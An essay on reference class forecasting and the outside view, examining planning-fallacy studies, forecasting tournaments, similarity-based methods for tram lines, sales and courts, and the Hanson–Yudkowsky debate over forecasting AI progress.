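Events up to late 2026 support this. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted a top score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September. The evaluation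 group METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimated the length of tasks that models can complete with 50 percent success, measured by the time a skilled person needs. On METR's largely software tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

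A forecaster who had classed AI with electricity would have done well at predicting productivity. If she had used the same class to predict what models would be able to do, she would probably have expected too little, as many people did. This is because the slow part of electricity's history was rebuilding factories, whereas a model can take a mathematics test before any firm has reorganised around it. Which past cases are most like AI therefore depends on the outcome someone wants to forecast, just as the likeness of the bags at Goodman's airport depends on the purpose of the comparison.

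| Outcome | What it mainly depends on | Past cases to start from |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a new benchmark next year | How fast models improve | Earlier AI benchmarks |
| US output per hour in five years | How fast firms change how they work | Electricity, computers |
| The size of a growth jump, if AI sets one off | What happens when a whole economy finds a faster way to grow | Farming, industry |
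| Whether people keep control of AI | What AI systems aim at and how capable they are | Disputed |

The productivity figure is consistent with both comparisons. If AI is like electricity, the gains should take years or decades to appear. Hanson's series also has long stretches of steady growth before each jump. In IEEE Spectrum he estimated that if the next jump were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Until that departure, growth would look ordinary. A growth rate of 2.1 percent is evidence only against the view that AI would have transformed the economy by now.

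The capability results are stronger evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology, though they don't refute it. Narayanan separates what models can do from what people do with them, so he can accept rapid progress in capabilities and still expect slow change in use. But one reason for expecting slow change was that the models might not be good enough, and that reason is now much weaker. The forecast therefore depends more on firms and institutions adapting slowly.

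Part of the 2010 disagreement over reference classes arose because Hanson, taw and Yudkowsky were forecasting different things. Hanson's class was about the speed of growth, taw's was about whether to believe a certain kind of prediction, and Yudkowsky's was about how far the future would break with the past. If the economy began to double every month, taw would be wrong, but Hanson and Yudkowsky could both claim to be right.

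People can also disagree when they are forecasting the same outcome. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were both asking how far a single AI project might pull ahead of its rivals. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were spread less unequally. He attributed this difference mainly to leaks of information, which let others copy the leaders, and he expected leaks to keep limiting anyone's lead. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself would be more like the first replicator, which had no competitors to share with. Hanson said he couldn't imagine that they disagreed about anything important in Yudkowsky's account of how life began. Yet by Hanson's estimate, their probabilities for the same outcome differed by a factor of more than ten.

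## Does the outside view's record carry over to unprecedented cases?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the outside view's success with ordinary projects was a reason to use it for AI. The studies behind that success support the method, but less straightforwardly than its reputation suggests.

### Late theses

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) reported five studies of how students predict when they will finish tasks. In the first, the researchers asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished before the records stopped had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The researchers also asked for a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half of the students finished by then.

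In another study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Roughly 71 percent of their thoughts were about their plans for it, and 7 percent were about earlier projects.

The fourth study comes closest to a test of the outside view. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

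| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling the past made little difference unless students had to connect it to the current task. The third group, which had to do this, made predictions that were almost exactly right on average, but individual students missed by as much as before. Some had become too pessimistic, and their errors balanced those of the students who were still too optimistic. An accurate average is useful to a transport department that pays for a hundred projects, because it cares about the total. It is less useful to someone forecasting an unprecedented event, who has only one case to predict.

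The third group also didn't simply adopt their own base rate. Students said that they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline. Applying that figure directly would have produced forecasts of about 5.7 days for the one-week deadline and 12.7 for the two-week deadline. Students took 4.3 and 9.1 days on average, so these forecasts would have been 1.4 and 3.6 days too late, while the students who only made a prediction were 1.3 days too early.

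Buehler and colleagues don't know why students finished this assignment so much sooner than they remembered finishing others. The students may have remembered badly, or an hour at a computer may be unlike most coursework. The experimenters had defined the class as short assignments with specific deadlines, which seems reasonable but was still misleading. Buehler and colleagues list the difficulty of saying which experiences count as similar as one reason people neglect their past.

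It is also uncertain whether consulting the past was what helped the third group. Those students had also imagined events going worse than planned, and there was no group that did this without consulting the past.

In the last study, 123 other students predicted when the members of the prediction-only group would finish. About 48 percent of these observers mentioned the past, compared with 2 percent of the people doing the task. But the observers' predictions were too pessimistic by 1.7 days on average, and no more accurate than those of the people doing the task. The paper acknowledges having no compelling evidence that people can use memories of past tasks to make more accurate estimates. It therefore gives much stronger evidence that people ignore the past than that the past is a good guide.

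### Investments and films

The private-equity study by Lovallo and colleagues bears more directly on the objection because it compared two methods that both depend on judging what is similar. A reference class did better than a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a related exercise, in which a private-equity group forecast the rate of return on an investment step by step. Its median estimate was about 50 percent. The group then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that its estimate was more than double what the most similar ones had returned. The article doesn't report what the investment earned, so the exercise does not show which view was right.

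In their second study, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenues. Their method, *similarity-based forecasting*, was more accurate than regression models, which are statistical formulas that predict revenue from variables such as a film's budget. Lovallo explains the procedure in *How to take the ‘outside view’*, a McKinsey podcast. The researchers chose 40 earlier films by genre, actors and story line. People who had seen only a poster and a line or two about a new film then rated its similarity to the earlier ones. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual variables, the average error was 25 percent. A studio head told Lovallo that his own average error was 100 percent, and that he usually compared a new film with one earlier film and never with more than two.

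In this study, judgments of similarity improved the forecast, much as in the similarity-weighted formula. That is a problem both for people who defend the outside view as free of such judgments and for people who think the judgments make it worthless. But films may be an unusually good case. People who enjoyed one film buy tickets for another because it looks similar, so the audience's sense of likeness helps cause the revenue, while a tram line's delay has no comparable cause.

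Even a handful of analogies can help if people use them systematically. *Structured analogies for forecasting* tested a procedure in which experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the present one, and match each case's outcome to the possible outcomes of the present one. Someone else then works out the forecast. For decisions made in eight conflicts, 46 percent of these forecasts were right, compared with 32 percent when experts had no such help, though more than half were still wrong.

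A McKinsey Quarterly article goes further and argues that even ground-breaking innovations have a reference class, because there is "nothing new under the sun". Its example is EMI, the Beatles' record company, which entered the market for medical scanners in the 1970s. EMI researcher Godfrey Hounsfield had developed the CT scanner, for which he later won a Nobel Prize. Competitors with established sales networks overtook EMI, which lost money and left the market. Lovallo would have compared EMI with other newcomers to the field and with other advances in medical devices, and he thinks EMI's chance of success would have looked low.

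It probably would have, but someone at EMI could have proposed inventors with a long technical lead instead, and the newcomers are easy to prefer now that we know what happened. Lovallo warns that people can adjust the cases to get the answer they want, and advises teams to agree on them before anyone sees the result. This is *outcome-blind selection*, fixing which cases belong to a class before looking at how they turned out. Nobody who knows what happened to EMI can fully do this for EMI, so the example doesn't show that the method would have worked there.

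### Forecasters who chose their own classes

The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed the results of one team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year, volunteers could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

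The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 70 percent chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Chang and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to training that took less than an hour and included advice to look for comparison classes and base rates. Trained forecasters did better in all four years, by 6 to 12 percent. This is good evidence for the training as a whole, but the training also covered much else, including averaging estimates and watching for common biases.

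Defenders of the outside view seldom mention another randomly chosen group from the first year, which learned to question assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine the best and worst cases. This approach is much closer to an inside view. That group improved by 11 percent and the group that learned about base rates by 10 percent, a difference too small to mean anything.

The evidence about reference classes comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts with explanations that cited comparison classes, of which there were 580, had an average score of 0.17 after adjusting for question difficulty, the best of the ten principles. The average was 0.37 when trained forecasters ticked no box and 0.49 for untrained forecasters.

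But the forecasters decided for themselves when to use a reference class. They may have done so mainly when a good one was easy to find, and those who thought to use one may have been better forecasters anyway. They also chose the classes themselves, judging, for example, which past missile tests were like the next one. This makes the result more relevant to the objection, because if the choice of class were hopelessly arbitrary, it would be surprising for forecasts that relied on one to do so well.

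Chang and colleagues conclude that the outside view helps even with events that sceptics call unique. Sceptics point out that nobody can rerun 2014 to find out how often Greece leaves the euro, but many events are unique in that sense, including the writing of any thesis. A forecaster can still learn from earlier debt crises and earlier threats to leave international agreements that governments rarely take such a drastic step within a few months. Questions with no close precedents are harder, and a good score on questions about Greece doesn't show how well anyone would do on them.

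The paper's example of a neglected base rate shows that a reference class can help or mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4 percent of the world's countries had nuclear weapons, about 13 percent had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and in the Middle East the figure was 3 countries in 18, or 17 percent. All these rates should have made the analysts less confident. But Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the rate was presumably higher among countries that had recently done so. That class would have seemed at least as reasonable in 2003, and it would have supported the wrong conclusion that Iraq had such weapons.

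### Regrouping the railways

Forecasts can depend on the choice of reference class even when there are plenty of ordinary cases. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”*, a post from May 2026, reports a study of mass transit projects in the United States. Planners usually group such projects under labels like "light rail" and "metro", but the study used an algorithm to group them by features such as track length, number of stations, share of the line underground and type of train. The algorithm did not use outcomes such as costs or completion dates.

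The new groups had different records of cost and delay, so the allowances a planner would add to a budget or schedule changed too, as did the spread of outcomes within each group. The post doesn't give the size of these changes, but Flyvbjerg's figures for Britain indicate how much can depend on the class. They show how much a planner should add to a cost estimate, given the risk of going over budget that the government will accept.

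| Accepted risk of going over budget | Added to a road estimate | Added to a rail estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

If the guided busway is estimated to cost 100 million, classing it as a railway instead of a road adds 25 million to the budget at a 50 percent risk and 23 million at a 10 percent risk. Lowering the risk from 50 to 10 percent adds 30 million if it is classed as a road and 28 million if it is classed as a railway. So the choice of class matters almost as much as the choice of risk, which ministers can at least debate openly. The 2026 post recommends that planners justify their definition of similarity, try alternatives and disclose how much the allowance changes. It still describes the outside view as one of the best remedies for optimism.

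Planners have begun to study similarity directly. In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) used interviews to identify six properties that make projects similar, and tested forecasts on 52 real projects. They describe reference class forecasting as a way to bypass human judgment, but the six properties depended on the judgment of the people they interviewed.

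### The same bag

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) states that planners' allowances assume a project will do no better or worse than similar ones in the past. Planners can then adjust the result. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) makes this adjustment part of the last step, where the forecaster asks whether the new project is riskier than those in the class. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that most large projects suit the method well because they are new to the place that builds them but use well-known technology. For example, a city's first subway is new to that city, but its planners can learn from many subways elsewhere.

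Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for familiar kinds of projects but objects to extending it beyond them. In *Planning Fallacy*, he calls asking how long similar projects took a "fairly reliable" remedy for anyone doing something broadly like them. In his 2008 dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, Phaecrinon remarks that Kahneman had generalised over things almost as alike as tosses of one coin. He argues that calling several different things "cyclical processes" doesn't make them random samples from a single population.

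In a 2021 online discussion of a post by Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky argued that the experiments in which people did well with the outside view all involved another draw from "the same bag", such as predicting when you will finish this year's Christmas shopping from when you finished in earlier years. He thought superforecasters succeeded by extending a steady twenty-year trend for another five years. Neither success, he argued, would justify picking five historical events with the same outcome, declaring a sixth event to be like them and predicting that outcome again.

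If 30 of 100 balls drawn from a bag are red, the next ball from that bag has about a 30 percent chance of being red. Drawing another thousand balls would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help us predict draws from a different bag unless we had some reason to think the two bags were alike.

As a description of the evidence, though, Yudkowsky's claim is too strong. The students' computer assignment was not quite the same kind of task as their earlier coursework. One of the tournament questions was whether anyone would enforce a no-fly zone over Syria, and forecasters had no steady twenty-year trend to extend for that. So some of the outside view's successes did involve a debatable choice of reference class. But they were still forecasts about familiar kinds of institutions, which is very different from forecasting what happens when a machine can redesign itself.

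Another participant in the discussion replied that the difference was one of degree. Next Christmas isn't a year chosen at random from the past decade, so treating it as if it were is already a judgment. You also have to decide whether to count the last ten years, all the years since you grew up, or your whole life. The participant agreed that this is much easier than judging when AI will reach some level of ability. Even the easier judgment can fail, as it did in December 2020, when many shops had to close and a person's earlier record was a poor guide.

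This reply seems right. Phaecrinon himself says that analogies become less reliable as the differences grow. In his example, someone who has watched many people sleep can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours, but should be less confident about a cat. A forecaster can put a number on such doubts. Suppose the base rate in a class is 30 percent, and she would otherwise give the outcome a 50 percent chance. If she is 95 percent sure that the base rate applies to the new case, her forecast is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 50 = 31 percent. If she is only 20 percent sure, it is 46 percent.

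These two uses of the outside view differ only in degree, but the difference is large. In the second forecast, the reference class has lost most of its influence, and the result depends almost entirely on where the 50 percent came from.

### Rule One

Yudkowsky also proposed a test, which he called Rule One. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, then the forecaster is using an analogy, whatever she calls it. A small example shows that this test can't settle disputes over classes unless someone decides which likenesses matter.

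Suppose a class consists of two finished tram lines, and we score each line on the difficulty of its terrain and the novelty of its technology. The first line scores (0, 0) and the second (4, 0). The new line scores (2, 5), so its terrain is of middling difficulty but its technology is very unfamiliar. One way to measure how different two lines are is

distance = √(terrain difference² + w × novelty difference²),

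where w is the weight given to novelty. The two old lines are 4 apart whatever w is. If novelty counts as much as terrain, w is 1, and the new line is √(4 + 25), or about 5.4, from each of them. That is more than 4, so by Rule One the forecast is an analogy. If w is 0.1, the distance is √(4 + 2.5), or about 2.5, and the same forecast passes as a proper outside view. The result changes when w is 0.48. Rule One therefore needs a similarity measure, just as the choice of class did.

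The old lines can't help to choose the weight, because both used familiar technology and their records contain no information about how much unfamiliar technology matters. In unprecedented cases, often no member of the class has the feature that makes the case new, so a forecaster who counts only past outcomes can't learn that feature's effect.

Adding a badly chosen case can also make a class pass the rule. If we add a third line to the class at (20, 0), on far more difficult terrain, the average distance between members rises from 4 to about 13.3, with equal weights. The new line being forecast is then about 9.8 from the members on average, which is less than they differ from one another. The class now passes, even though the new line hasn't changed and the class has become a worse match for it.

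Yudkowsky would surely reply that nobody should use such a mixed class, and that he was offering only a rule of thumb. It is a useful one. This year's Christmas shopping will pass under almost any sensible weights, and a comparison of death with sleep will fail under most of them. If the result depends on the weights, the forecaster has at least learned which disagreement matters. A forecast that fails may still be worth something, since the experts who worked through a few analogies did better than those who had no method, but studies of much closer cases are not evidence for it.

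### Borrowed authority

In a 2021 post, Kokotajlo described being told that because nobody has ever seen AI take off (improve explosively once it matches human abilities), any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be a much better way to predict the next take-off if there had already been many.

He complained that people used "outside view" for much more than reference classes, including extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing claims because they sound weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class. Researchers had tested reference class forecasting, and he argued that its good reputation was giving credibility to methods they hadn't tested. For instance, someone who suspects that her friends are biased toward expecting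 AI soon might shift her own forecast a few years later and call this the outside view. But she has chosen the size of the correction by intuition, and may not have considered biases in the other direction.

Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using the term "outside view" and name the particular method instead. Yudkowsky doubted this would help, because people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" and keep picking the class that gave the answer they wanted.

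Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, defended the term. In his experience, people usually made clear which kind of outside view they meant, and he suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" to avoid implying that there was only one. He also thought that most of the methods on Kokotajlo's list rely on statistics or a class of similar cases, without a model of what causes the outcome. Deferring to experts, for example, means relying on how often experts in a field have been right.

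Garfinkel mainly argued that an outside view doesn't have to be very reliable to improve on reasoning from causes, because people who reason that way about complicated social events often do very badly. He also used Tetlock's research to answer the complaint about reference class tennis. Any political question has a great many possible classes and no clear rule for choosing among them, yet forecasters in the tournaments seemed to manage. He granted that this was only a little evidence about other subjects, where the choice might be much harder.

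Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He liked reference classes and thought every method on his list had its uses, but he wanted to judge each one separately. He has the better case on the evidence. The tournaments aren't evidence that distrusting weird claims works, since the forecasters probably almost never did that. Garfinkel is right that a poor method can still beat a worse one, but that has to be shown for the subject in question. In the tournament's first year, forecasters trained in causes and scenarios did as well as those trained in base rates.

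Garfinkel gave an example of an outside view that he thought people had neglected. Some had argued that AI systems had recently become about as intelligent as insects, just as computers had become about as powerful as insect brains, so human-level AI might arrive when computers matched the human brain. Garfinkel pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had thought in 1990 that AI had recently reached the level of insects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached that level in the 1970s. Since intelligent people had been forming this impression for decades, another such impression was weak evidence.

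This was a fair criticism of the argument, and several members of his reference class were quite alike. But they were all judgments about AI, so they could show only that such judgments are unreliable, not that human-level AI was far away. In the years that followed, AI advanced faster than most forecasters had expected.

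## Can past data choose the similarity measure?

Whether the new tram line passed Yudkowsky's Rule One depended on how much weight novelty had, and the forecaster could not set that weight from the old lines. In other cases past records can help. Mary's doctor can use the weighted-frequency formula to forecast her operation once someone has decided how much age, body weight and blood pressure count. Gilboa and colleagues propose trying many sets of weights on patients whose outcomes are already known and keeping the set that predicts those outcomes best, rather than leaving the choice to the doctor.

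### Hiding the known outcomes

The procedure has five steps.

1. Give each recorded feature a weight. The weights turn the differences between two patients into a distance d, and the similarity weight is e⁻ᵈ. It is 1 for identical patients, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3.
2. Hide the outcome of one past patient and forecast it from all the others.
3. Do this for every past patient, square each error and add up the squares.
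4. Try other weights, and keep those with the smallest total.
5. Use these weights to forecast Mary's operation.

Statisticians call the second step *leaving one out*. In *Empirical Similarity*, Gilboa and colleagues had already proposed estimating the measure from past observations, and they call the measure that fits best the "empirical similarity."

They call a probability "objective" if most reasonable people would agree on it. Two doctors who disagree about the importance of blood pressure will get the same forecast if they run this procedure on the same records. A statistician has to choose the distance formula and the measure of error, but Mary doesn't need a physician's opinion about which patients resemble her.

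Some judgment remains, since somebody decided to record blood pressure and not diet. But using past data to weight the features does respond to the second step of the objection, that the forecaster must choose which features count and how much. She chooses only the candidate features, and she can check their weights against known outcomes.

Learning from the data which features matter can break the concatenation axiom behind the formula, as the ten hospitals' records showed. Gilboa and colleagues suggest re-estimating the weights only occasionally, so that the axiom holds between updates, but they call this solution "rather awkward". The broken axiom is a problem more for the theory than for Mary, who can still check how well the weights predict.

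### Four tram lines

In *Learning What is Similar* (2018), the economists Argenziano and Gilboa use a simpler version that can be worked out by hand. A past case counts fully if it matches the new one on every feature the forecaster treats as relevant, and not at all otherwise. If no case matches, the forecast is 50 percent.

Suppose a city has records of four tram lines.

| Line | In a tunnel (A) | Private contractor (B) | Opened late |
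|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Fourth | No | No | No |

If only the tunnel counts, the planner forecasts each line from the other line with the same value of A, and all four forecasts are right. If only the contractor counts, she forecasts the first and third lines from each other and the second and fourth from each other, and all four forecasts are wrong.

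| Features that must match | Forecast chance of lateness | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | Right every time | 0 |
| Contractor | Wrong every time | 4 |
| Both | 50% every time, because no line matches | 1 |
| Neither | 33% for the late lines, 67% for the others | 1.78 |

So the planner should treat the tunnel as relevant and ignore the contractor. Matching on both features does worse than matching on the tunnel alone, because it leaves every class empty. The procedure can therefore find the right features and stop the planner from making her class too narrow.

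Now suppose the new line will run in a tunnel and have driverless trams (feature C). None of the four old lines had driverless trams, so every weight on C fits their outcomes equally well. But the forecast for the new line can depend heavily on that weight. When each feature is either present or absent, the distance between two lines under Gilboa and colleagues' formula is the square root of the sum of the weights of the features on which they differ. Let the tunnel have a weight of 9 and the contractor a weight of 0.

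| Weight on driverless trams | Distance to the late lines | Distance to the punctual lines | Forecast chance of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 16 | 4 | 5 | 73% |
| Very large | Very large | Almost the same | About 50% |

As the weight on C grows, the four old lines become about equally dissimilar to the new one, and the forecast moves toward their plain base rate. This also depends on the formula. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, leave out the square root, so the weight on C cancels and doesn't affect the forecast.

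In their 2018 paper, Argenziano and Gilboa note that including a feature with the same value in every record doesn't change the fit, and suggest dropping it by convention because tracking a feature takes effort. The convention is sensible, but a planner who follows it will forecast as though driverless trams made no difference, and she has no evidence for that.

### The first case with a new feature

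A single case with the new feature can change this. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss Poland's break from Soviet control in 1989. Earlier attempts had failed in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Poland's was the first after the Soviet Union adopted *glasnost*, its policy of openness. Someone who ignores glasnost counts one success in three attempts, while someone who treats it as relevant counts two failures before the policy and one success after it.

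Under the leave-one-out rule, ignoring glasnost gives a total squared error of 1.5 and using it gives 0.25, so the rule favours using it. If Poland had failed, ignoring glasnost would have given no error. Poland's success therefore affected the forecast for the next country both by adding a success to the record and by making the two earlier failures count for less.

A precedent can also remove a feature from the similarity measure. Before 2008 no African-American candidate had won the US presidency, so race helped to predict who would lose. Barack Obama's victory was enough for the rule to drop race, given Argenziano and Gilboa's assumptions about how many candidates had tried.

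These examples seem true to how people react to a surprising precedent, but they are less reassuring as a method for finding out what matters. Poland has a coast, while Hungary and Czechoslovakia had none, so using "has a coast" instead of glasnost gives the same error of 0.25. But a forecaster who used it would have expected the next attempt in Czechoslovakia to fail, and it succeeded before the end of 1989. Nobody would have taken the coast seriously, but the record of those three attempts contained no reason to dismiss it.

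### Many features, few cases

The tram example has a similar weakness. If two of the four lines share a feature that has nothing to do with delays, it still has a one in three chance of separating the late lines from the punctual ones perfectly, because four lines can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. If the city records ten such features, and they are independent, the chance that at least one separates the lines perfectly is about 98 percent. With 20 lines, ten of them late, the chance for a single unrelated feature that ten lines have drops to about 1 in 92,000.

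Argenziano and Gilboa prove a general result of this kind. If the outcome depends in a fixed, continuous way on a few features, and the forecaster has many independent observations, the best-fitting measures will almost certainly agree on which features matter, and they will give similar forecasts. If there are many features relative to the number of observations, very different measures will probably fit about equally well.

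Their examples are boiling water and revolutions. Only a few conditions matter for boiling water, such as temperature and air pressure, and anyone can repeat the experiment to get more data. Historians can't run more revolutions, and they can always propose another military, economic or social feature that might be relevant. So experts with the same records can reason well and still disagree about revolutions. Then Gilboa's procedure doesn't produce a probability that is objective in his own sense, because reasonable people won't agree on it.

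Finding the best measure can also be computationally hard. With 30 features, a forecaster has over a billion sets of features to choose from. Argenziano and Gilboa show that the search is NP-complete, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of features grows. More computing power would speed up the search, but it wouldn't help the forecaster choose among several measures that fit the same few cases.

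### Sales forecasts

Companies provide much better data than revolutions. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth*, used records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. As in Theising's later study, they built a class of peers for each firm, but they chose the peers on one predictor at a time. When they compared the forecasts with actual sales growth, past operating margins (the share of sales left as profit after operating costs) were particularly good for choosing peers.

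This test is stricter than leaving one out, which lets the planner in the tram example forecast an early line from a later one, as no forecaster could have done at the time. In the company study, a peer could enter a class only if its outcome was already known when the forecast was due. The researchers used outcomes to judge which predictors worked, but not to decide whether a particular firm belonged in a class.

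They checked where each firm's actual growth fell within the spread of its class. If the forecasts are sound, about a tenth of firms should land in the lowest tenth of their spread, a tenth in the next, and so on. This is a good test of whether a spread is too narrow or too optimistic, but a weaker one of whether the class is informative, because a class of all American firms could also pass if growth rates stayed stable.

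In the follow-up, Theising combined several predictors. Past margins and past sales growth did well again, and compressing many related variables into a few improved the results by 38 to 71 percent, depending on the forecast horizon. The whole approach assumes, as Theising states, that the predictors relate to sales growth in much the same way over time. So someone still has to judge that the present resembles the past in which features matter. With 70 years of records, a forecaster can check how well the assumption held in earlier decades.

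### Smokers and handbags

Courts might use similar methods. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer wants to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes her ordinary risk look low. The company's lawyer points out that she smokes.

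Cheng treats rival classes as rival statistical models. A class that is too broad leaves out useful information, and one that is too narrow fits accidents in the data. Statisticians have formulas that balance these errors, such as the *Akaike information criterion*:

score = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates the model estimates, and L is the probability of the observed records if those rates are right. A lower score is better, so an extra rate is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

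Suppose that among 100 women who were never near a spill, 20 developed cancer. They include 50 smokers, of whom 15 developed it, and 50 non-smokers, of whom 5 did. Fifty of the women own blue handbags, and 11 of these developed cancer, compared with 9 of the other 50. (Cheng mentions blue handbags as an absurd basis for a class; the numbers are invented.)

| Classes | Rates estimated | Score |
|---|---|---|
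| All women together | 1 | 102.1 |
| Smokers and non-smokers | 2 | 97.6 |
| Handbag owners and others | 2 | 103.8 |

The jury should separate smokers from non-smokers and ignore handbags, which makes the woman's ordinary risk 30 percent instead of 20. But if the records covered only 20 women and each group's cancer rate stayed the same, the score would be 22.0 for all women together and 22.7 for the split by smoking, so the jury should use the broader class. Reichenbach required "reliable" statistics but didn't specify how many cases that takes. This criterion gives a definite answer, though others penalise extra rates differently and may give a different one in close cases.

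Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best class, but he thinks a court only needs to decide which side's class is better. This seems right for a trial, although the better of two self-serving proposals may still be poor. A forecaster working alone has no opponent to propose a class she overlooked.

The mathematician James Franklin replied in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010) that courts could more simply find the features that correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. He concedes that this fails when the class is empty. His example is Jones, a Texan philosopher, in a world where 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem unsolved. John Smith's case raises the same problem, and Cheng's score doesn't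 solve it either, because no one can test a rate for a combination that never appears in the records.

### Ten thousand patients and one

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem shrinks when predictions are made about thousands of people at once, as modern forecasting systems do. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within twelve weeks. The models agree about most of its 10,000 patients, but for 1,000 of them the first gives 30 percent and the second gives 50 percent.

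Those 1,000 patients are themselves a reference class, and the hospital can look up what happened to them. If 460 came back, the first model was 16 points too low on average and the second was 4 points too high. The hospital corrects both by those amounts, which lowers their average squared error, and then looks for another large group on which the models disagree. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end. They end only when large disagreements are rare. Roth and Tolbert roughly calculate that 34,000 records and 800 rounds are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within five points of each other for 95 percent of people.

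This is an impressive answer to reference class tennis where such records exist. Neither side has to concede that the other chose the right features, because they can test their disagreement directly. But two models can agree and still be wrong. In the invented reoffending example, two models that gave everyone a 60 percent risk would both be 20 points off for younger men. Comparing the models wouldn't reveal this error, so someone would have to think of checking age and sex together.

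Roth and Tolbert also say that their method can't solve the problem for one individual. They borrow an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger about a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. How likely he is to have paid depends, they say, on whether we class him with the crowd, the Scouts or the Canadians.

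With these numbers, Alfred must have paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not settle whether Alfred did, and no amount of data about other rodeos would show what he did at this one.

In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (2023), the philosopher Oliver Buchholz is more hopeful about some individual predictions. He discusses deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many layers of simple units. When there are too many features for the amount of data, older statistical methods usually need to drop some to avoid fitting chance patterns. Large networks can often keep thousands of features, match their training examples perfectly and still predict new ones well.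 Buchholz suggests that training tends to give irrelevant features little or no influence. In effect, such a network uses a very narrow reference class without the usual loss of reliability.

Roth and Tolbert disagree, pointing out that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person. Both sides have a point, because a network's accuracy is an average over many cases, and two networks can be right equally often while being wrong about different people. This matters less to an insurer with a million customers than to a patient. Buchholz also limits the claim to settings with a great deal of data, and the standard theory assumes that new cases come independently from the same source as the training examples, which Yudkowsky calls the "same bag".

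### The next war

Estimating the weights from data doesn't work for forecasting a war in the Middle East, the case that Gilboa and colleagues exempt from their own method. Past wars are hard to count, and it isn't clear how far back the records should go. Biblical wars were fought over some of the same ground, but they may not be relevant to a modern army, and there is less reason to trust the accounts of them. A forecaster could in principle treat a war's date as one more feature and estimate its weight, but there are too few wars to estimate it well along with the weights for military strength, type of government and economic conditions.

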